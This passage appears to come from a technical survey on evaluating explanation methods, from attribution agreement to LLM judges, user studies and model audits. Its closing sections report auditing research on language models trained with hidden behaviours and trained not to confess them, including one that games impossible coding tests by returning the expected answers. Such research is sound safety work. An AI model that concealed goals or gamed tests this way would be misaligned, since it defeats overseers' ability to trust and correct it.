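Unlike feature agreement, rank agreement requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement requires it to have the same sign. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, feature agreement was higher than most of the stricter measures. Some of that agreement was inevitable because the researchers compared the top five of seven features, and any two top fives share at least three. Two random top fives share an average of $5/7\approx0.71$ of their features.

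Agreement was much lower on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1 for the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but gradients and integrated gradients disagreed. This is unsurprising given their formulas, because the two methods in each pair give identical scores on a linear model. Agreement within either pair is therefore little evidence that its scores suit the user's question.

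In the X-ray example with a black reference input, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the marker 0.2 and the dark region 0. The plain gradient gives them 0.2 and −0.8. A majority vote would reject the plain gradient four to one, although it is the only method that shows the network using the dark region.

In Yang and Kim's experiment with real networks, most of the explainers similarly gave a high score to a pasted dog that barely affected the output.

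*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations visually, takes a more favourable view of agreement. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar accounts of several features in a credit dataset, such as loan length and size. The paper treats this as stronger evidence that the result isn't an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the relationship is right. That is reasonable, but the three methods shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so a match between them mainly confirms the calculation and adds less evidence than LIME's agreement does.

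Developers can also create agreement between explainers through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them, which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but its developers can't then cite the agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners, who picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, or on how well the explanation matched their intuition. The widely quoted finding that 86% of practitioners rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules (such as using a favourite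 algorithm), five had no solution, and two suggested using a metric.

A metric can help choose between explainers only if it can detect the relevant fault. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined attributions that favour certain words or positions in a text regardless of their meaning. In models that had failed to learn their task, plain gradients had the strongest bias. Yet their sufficiency was 0.00, which normally indicates a faithful explanation, and other explainers also scored 0.00. Comprehensiveness was no more helpful. A likely reason is that such a model's output hardly changes no matter which words are deleted, so neither metric has anything to measure.

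### Combining explanations

Some researchers combine the outputs of several explainers into a meta-explanation. The easiest way is to take the mean or median of each feature's scores. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) cites earlier work in which this reduced the typical error.

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between explainers. Suppose each of $K$ explainers has the same bias $b$, plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

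$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With $b=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.4$, the expected squared error is 0.41 for one explainer and 0.29 for the average of four. It stays above 0.25 even with a thousand explainers. Adding explainers also makes the average fluctuate less, so it looks more trustworthy.

Mollas and colleagues select one of each feature's scores instead of averaging them. Their truthfulness test raises and lowers each feature slightly and runs the model after each change. A positive score passes if the output rises and falls with the feature, a negative score passes if the output moves in the opposite direction, and a score of zero passes if the output stays about the same. The method then works through the features, starting with the one whose changes affected the output most. For each feature it takes the largest score that passed, without letting any feature outrank an earlier one. A feature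 with no passing score gets zero.

In the worked example, three explainers give one feature scores of 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4. Only the −0.4 passes the test, so the meta-explanation uses it even though the other two scores are positive. The test doesn't depend on a black reference input, so it would also reject all four zeros in the X-ray example, where brightening the dark region lowers the output.

The comparison becomes circular again if someone uses truthfulness to compare the meta-explanation with the explainers it draws on. Whenever at least one explainer has a passing score for a feature, the meta-explanation has one too. If the test uses the same changes as the selection did, the meta-explanation can't score lower than any of those explainers, however badly truthfulness fits the user's purpose.

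Truthfulness can be a poor fit for judging SHAP. It requires a score to predict the effect of small changes, while SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to a reference, and the two can have opposite signs. Mollas and colleagues know this and argue that people read SHAP scores as directions anyway. In their example, a loan applicant adds a co-applicant with a higher income because the explanation suggests that it will help, but the decision score doesn't change.

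### One model writes the label, another tests it

Language models now do much of the labelling of neurons and SAE features. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023:

1. A language model reads passages of text, along with numbers showing how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. Another language model, or a second copy of the same one, reads only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's response to each word.
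3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's actual responses, for example by computing a correlation.

Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river, and the label is just "the word *bank*". In the sentence "She left the bank and walked along the muddy bank", the predictor predicts a response to both uses of "bank", but the neuron responds only to the second. The correlation over the ten words is 0.67. With the label "*bank*, as in a river", the correlation would be 1.

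This procedure is less circular than it sounds because the actual responses come from the network under study, so two language models can't raise the score just by agreeing with each other. But the score depends heavily on the test passages. If researchers take them only from texts that activate the neuron strongly, they may not include any mention of financial banks, and both labels will score 1.

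The labeller and the predictor can also both associate a phrase, such as "formal transitions", with the same odd set of words. A label that uses the phrase will then score highly but mislead a person who reads it. Having people, or a very different language model, make some of the predictions would test for this. A high score also may not reflect anything the network learned, since neurons and features can respond to particular words even in transformers with random weights.

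### Rating an explanation without the model

When a language model simply rates an explanation, there are no responses to check its rating against, as there are in the labelling test. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of models trained on tabular data. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which looks for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction. GPT-5.4 played four roles, from developer to end user, and scored the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness.

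To assess faithfulness, GPT-5.4 had to judge how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. It had a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explainer, the explanation itself and, for single predictions, the prediction and some of the input values, but it couldn't run the model. In the X-ray example, a judge with only this information couldn't discover that the score of 0 was misleading.

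The researchers compared the faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with calculated metrics. Rank stability measures whether features keep their order when the input changes slightly. The removal test is a version of the deletion curve that plots the fall in output instead of the output itself.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated faithfulness and rank stability | 0.749 |
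| Rated faithfulness and the removal test | −0.127 |
| Language-model and human ratings, all qualities | 0.693 |

Higher values on the removal test should mean a more faithful explanation, so the correlation should be positive, but it is slightly negative. The test has faults, as earlier sections showed, but it at least uses the model's responses. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right. For example, the black-paint explainer would be very stable because it would give the dark region a score near zero on every similar X-ray.

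Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that even the link with stability may partly come from a general difference between the two explainers, because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. If a judge gave every SHAP explanation a 5 and every LIME explanation a 3 because of their names, the ratings would correlate with stability even though the judge had never told a stable SHAP explanation from an unstable one. This is a serious possibility because the choice of explainer accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings across the five methods. Calculating the correlation separately for SHAP and LIME, or hiding their names from the judge, would help settle the question.

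The agreement with people is encouraging but narrow. All 48 participants rated explanations of a single case, a telephone customer who might cancel a contract. The correlation of 0.693 is based on average ratings of four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE, on eight qualities, which gives 32 pairs of numbers. People and GPT-5.4 may agree only that such explanations are clearer than they are useful. The correlations for individual qualities ranged from −0.894 for usefulness for action to 1 for simplicity. Each is based on just four explanations, and the 0.8 for faithfulness is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items match at least that well one time in six.

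The participants couldn't run the model either. Their agreement with GPT-5.4 suggests that it can predict people's opinions of an explanation, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. The researchers recommend GPT-5.4 for large-scale screening alongside human studies and calculated metrics. That seems sensible for perceived qualities such as clarity.

### An answer the judge already knows

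Comparing an explanation with published findings looks safer than asking for an opinion on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that investigates the components of a language model. The agent receives a list of components, mostly attention heads, that take part in a task, and it chooses its own experiments. For example, it can replace a head's output with that head's output on another text and measure the effect. It then describes what each component does, and Claude groups components with similar roles.

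The researchers tested the agent on six tasks for which people had already published such an analysis. In one, GPT-2 has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The agent came fairly close to the human analyses, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in a single step.

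The researchers then asked Claude to describe the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, and it listed specific heads and their published roles. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit. The agent had given no sign of this during the investigation. It didn't mention recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and made mistakes. For some other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

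To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Accuracy stayed about the same up to $\alpha=0.7$ and fell sharply beyond that. Noise should hardly matter if the agent were only reciting the paper, so memory can't explain everything. The stable accuracy up to that point is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern in the remaining 30%. Finding the pattern is possible if the noise differs between results while the pattern repeats. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test, as would a model built to contain a known circuit.

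The published answers can also be wrong. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A judge that compares answers with the published label would mark a more accurate description as a mistake.

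Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test with no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it passes on (OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

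where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's predictions for the next token. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, the score is 0.6.

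| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

(The last column shows how well the silhouette scores of different groupings tracked their agreement with the published groups.)

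Neither Claude nor GPT-5 does any of the scoring. Memorising a paper's words wouldn't raise the scores, but memorising its groups would, to the extent that the groups are good. The test also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct. If the agent grouped the heads correctly but described the name-copying heads as punctuation heads, its silhouette score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues call the approach a proof of concept.

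### Calibrating without a standard

Someone could object that this demand for independence can't be met, because scientists have to check every instrument with other instruments. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but other groups' detectors didn't find them. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector.

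One way to break the regress was to feed pulses of known strength into the detectors. Collins replied that this calibration assumes the artificial pulses resemble real waves. The standard objection to testing explainers on planted answers is likewise that they may not resemble real ones. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, argued that Collins had overstated the regress. Physicists had several separate reasons to reject Weber's result, including an error in a computer program and the fact that other groups found no waves using different methods of analysis.

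Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) gives an example of checking one instrument against another without circularity. Tiny dense bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they both produced the same false pattern. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the bodies are real, and neither microscope had to be certified in advance for it to count.

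Passing several tests is stronger evidence when the tests rely on different processes. Suppose an explainer is as likely to be right as wrong, and a test passes 90% of right explainers and 30% of wrong ones. One pass raises the probability that the explainer is right to 75%. If further tests have the same pass rates and their errors are independent, a second pass raises it to 90% and a third to 96%. If the tests all depend on the same assumption and always give the same verdict, the probability stays at 75% after any number of passes.

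So the objection is right that every test of an explainer makes assumptions, but that doesn't excuse a circular test. For the X-ray network, a second deletion test with black paint has the same weaknesses as the first. Repainting the region grey, calculating the gradient, and adding the dark region to a healthy patient's X-ray all have weaknesses too, but not the same ones.

### Questions that expose a shared assumption

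1. What wrong explanation would pass this test? Try to construct one, as with the score of 0 for the dark region. If every wrong explanation you can think of would fail, the test is probably worth running.
2. Do the explainer and the metric remove features in the same way or use the same reference input? Change the metric's choice and leave the explainer's alone.
3. Did anyone use this metric, or a close relative, to train the explainer, filter its examples or tune its settings? If so, find a test that played no part in development and doesn't work by the same mechanism.
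4. Which of the agreeing explainers would give identical answers on a linear model? Count those as one witness.
5. What can the judge check for itself? If it receives only the explanation, hide the explainer's name, then substitute an explanation of a different model. A faithfulness rating that stays the same isn't measuring faithfulness.
6. Could the explainer or the judge know the expected answer? Ask each of them before providing any evidence, and repeat the test with shuffled evidence.
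7. Who wrote the answer key, and how often does it hold on new inputs? A label that fits 42% of cases needs correcting before it can be used to grade anyone else's.

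## Testing whether explanations help people and auditors

Researchers can test an explainer by measuring how well people perform a practical task with it. If doctors use heat maps to decide which of a model's diagnoses to distrust, researchers can count how many wrong diagnoses the doctors catch, without needing an ideal heat map for comparison. Asking people how helpful they found the maps isn't a substitute, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their performance.

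### Choosing the comparison groups

To find out whether heat maps help, researchers could randomly assign doctors to four groups.

| What the group sees | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | How well doctors do without an explanation |
| The diagnosis and an uninformative map | The effect of having any picture to look at |
| The diagnosis and the real heat map | The effect of the explainer |
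| The diagnosis and the model's confidence | Whether simpler information does as well |

Many studies include only the first and third groups. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that this comparison is too weak, because almost any coherent explanation will satisfy people more than none. They tested this by teaching online workers two chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. One group saw only the moves. Another also saw placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw reasons they could reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All the workers then solved new puzzles without help. Each puzzle's score was

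$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}},$$

so four moves in 25 seconds would score 0.1.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebo | Reusable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that any explanation satisfies people more than none. The practice scores are better evidence for including a placebo, because the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group given no explanation, even though the placebo contained no information about chess.

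On the final test, reusable reasons significantly beat the placebo but not the absence of an explanation. A study with only a placebo group might have concluded that the reasons helped, when part of the gap could come from the placebo doing harm. Researchers therefore need both groups. (The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the experiment says more about teaching chess than about any explainer.)

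### Predicting the model on new inputs

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) chose a task that can test many kinds of explainer. A person, whom they call a meta-predictor, studies some of a model's predictions along with explanations of them, then predicts what the model will do with new inputs.

People see the new inputs without explanations. Otherwise an explanation method could color its map red for one class and blue for the other, and people would score perfectly without learning anything about the model. People also have to predict the model's wrong answers, so knowing the right answer isn't enough.

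If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is one who has studied the same examples without them, the utility of the explainer is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}.$$

The overall score combines the results for several values of $K$. Colin and colleagues used three rounds, each with five examples to study and seven new images to predict. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios:

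- **Bias detection.** A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow.
- **Learning an expert strategy.** A classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which untrained people find hard.
- **Understanding failures.** A classifier often confused two species of fox, and half of the images shown were ones it had got wrong.

Each participant saw one of six kinds of attribution, no explanation, or a control map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

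| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

(Bold scores are significantly better than no explanation.)

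Grad-CAM helped most with the biased classifier. People who had studied its maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people without explanations. Plain gradients were among the least useful explainers for the biased classifier but did as well as any other method on leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both the biased classifier and leaves, and no method helped with foxes. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) summarises the findings as showing that attributions are good enough to identify simple biases but ineffective in complex scenarios.

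The scores are hard to compare across scenarios because they are ratios. Without explanations, people averaged 62% on huskies and wolves and 75% on leaves, so the highest possible scores were about 1.62 and 1.33. Grad-CAM's 1.34 on huskies and wolves represents just over half of the possible improvement, and the gradient's 1.13 on leaves represents nearly two fifths.

Colin and colleagues also compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion curve. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful explainers scored among the best on faithfulness. They conclude that making attributions more faithful doesn't by itself make them more useful. But the deletion curve is a flawed measure of faithfulness, which could partly explain the weak relationship.

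Their preferred explanation for the fox result is that an attribution shows where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. Two findings support this: the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox images, and explainers were generally less useful when those regions looked alike. Three scenarios are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

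### Finding a fault without a warning

Participants in the husky experiment saw examples in which the bias was visible, but an auditor may not know there is a fault or have any images that reveal it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened at most 10% of the time.

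They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned people about possible spurious signals in half of the conditions. The table gives median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
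| TCAV (importance of named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explainer was effective without a warning, since people didn't clearly reject the defective model. With a warning, only TCAV led them to reject it. But clear rejection is a demanding standard. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound model's, which might be enough to make an auditor investigate further.

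False alarms are a more serious problem. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Plain gradients had a similarity of 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag light up would therefore have little reason to conclude the model used it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic that some explainers can reveal unknown correlations, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explainer on this task.

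Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans, each of which associates a trigger with a wrong answer. For instance, a smiley-face sticker made a classifier label almost any photograph a bullfrog. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did.

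They also tested nine methods that generate images to provoke a chosen answer from the model, which don't require the auditor to have an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. People averaged below 50% correct with the best methods, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Showing people the images from all nine methods worked best overall, though not by a significant margin. Real auditing is probably harder, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and real auditors don't get a list that includes the right answer.

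### Catching errors at a new hospital

Hospitals might use heat maps to catch individual errors, on the assumption that a map highlighting the wrong area signals a wrong diagnosis. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this assumption with two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained both on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on the site and classifier.

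They measured a map's plausibility by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}.$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. The competing method was the model's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for flagging a disease. For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the table shows the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well each method separated correct flags from false alarms.

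| Site | Confidence | Heat map ($E$) | Change from adding $E$ to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

(For the last column, confidence also includes whether the prediction stayed the same when the X-ray was mirrored.)

Heat maps contained some information in Hanoi, but adding them made the error detector worse. The researchers had set the detector's weights at NIH, where slightly more concentrated maps went with more errors, and in Hanoi this relationship was reversed. Resetting the weights with labelled X-rays from Hanoi didn't clearly help. The reversal seems to come largely from differences between the two sites in which diseases the classifier flagged and how often each flag was wrong, since the maps were close to useless for most individual diseases at both sites.

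In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false alarms. Keeping the more confident half of the flags reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it only to 50.3%. For the transformer, adding heat maps to confidence changed the score by less than 0.005 at every site.

There is a mathematical link between the map and the score in the convolutional network. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the map $M_c$ for disease $c$ satisfies

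$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=HW(z_c-b_c),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z_c$ is the network's score for the disease, and $b_c$ is a constant. The map therefore spreads the existing score over the image and isn't a second opinion on the diagnosis. Its layout could still have been informative, but strong evidence for a false alarm usually lay inside the chest too.

Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomisation test on both classifiers, so passing that test doesn't make a map useful for catching errors. However, no radiologists used the maps, which is an important gap in the study. They might notice when a map highlights the wrong part of the lung, which $E$ would miss. Chapagai and colleagues recommend basing monitoring on confidence and using labelled local cases to adjust the thresholds.

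### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

An ordinary probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text directly from a language model's activations, is a natural baseline for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets. The properties to be predicted included whether a headline made the front page.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this first with the five methods alone and then with SAE probes included. Choosing by test scores would have been unfair, because an extra method could then never lower the result and would sometimes raise it by luck.

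With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes. When training data was mislabelled or test texts were altered, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes in direct comparisons. One SAE feature recognised "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the curve of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on the altered test, which involved translation into French.

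The apparent success of SAE probes shrank when ordinary probes could use the whole text too. When both used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they alone could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could as well.

The evidence is less clear on whether SAEs help people explore data. An SAE feature led the researchers to discover that a well-known grammar dataset labelled many ungrammatical sentences as correct. They later showed that logistic regression could identify such errors too, and concluded that SAEs weren't necessary. But errors are easier to identify once someone knows to look for them, and the SAE feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

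### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Four teams are too few to establish which tools helped, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to discourage the model from confessing. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation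 and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool uses only the audited model's outputs, not its internals. Another language model writes varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped mainly with models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped with particular behaviours. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, while the plain-text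 tool raised them to 15.

Sometimes the agent failed even though the tool had found relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low success rate can therefore result from a bad explainer, a badly presented explanation, or a weak investigator.

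### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from activations. A model trained to keep a particular word secret may represent that word in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is more often something in the prompt.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and wrongly said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it can return numbers up to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names probably misled the model.

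Each such experiment shows whether an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs, so it provides a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues put 1,294 of these questions to three language models. Each model had the original conversation, either alone or with one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

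| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | **0.814** | **0.819** | **0.793** |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. Making more tool calls didn't help Claude. The tools did change its answers, usually by making it predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for those that did not.

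The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned relevant concepts but almost never stated that one thing caused another. A reader could also learn most of their content from the conversation itself. A control using descriptions from an unrelated conversation would help show how much of the harm to Gemini came from misleading content and how much from the extra text.

One possible defence of these tools is that they generate hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

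The study also excluded tools that change activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the model has to predict. It therefore doesn't show that steering or other interventions are useless to auditors.

### Helpful but wrong, or right but unused

People can learn to predict a model's outputs from an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by snow, but the explainer always highlights the bare trees that appear in the same photographs. People who learn "bare trees mean wolf" will do well on similar photographs, so the explainer may get a high utility score. Testing them on photographs with bare trees but no snow, and with snow but no trees, would expose the error. So a task can test faithfulness only if it includes cases where the true explanation and plausible false ones lead to different predictions.

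An explanation can also be faithful but unusable, and this problem is harder to fix by choosing better cases. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the network will do with a photograph. If an explanation doesn't help people in a test, researchers can give them the explainer's main finding in one plain sentence and repeat the task. If people then do better, that suggests the presentation was at fault. If their performance stays the same, the finding may be wrong, or people may already have been able to work it out.

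Results may not carry over to other users or settings. The best explainer for huskies wasn't the best for leaves, and the most useful auditing tool depended on how the researchers had trained the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that training methods strongly affect how interpretable such test models are. Colin and colleagues add that novices and experts may need different explanations. A hospital would therefore learn more from a small trial with its own radiologists and X-rays than from a large one with online workers, provided the small trial included a comparison group who saw only the model's confidence.
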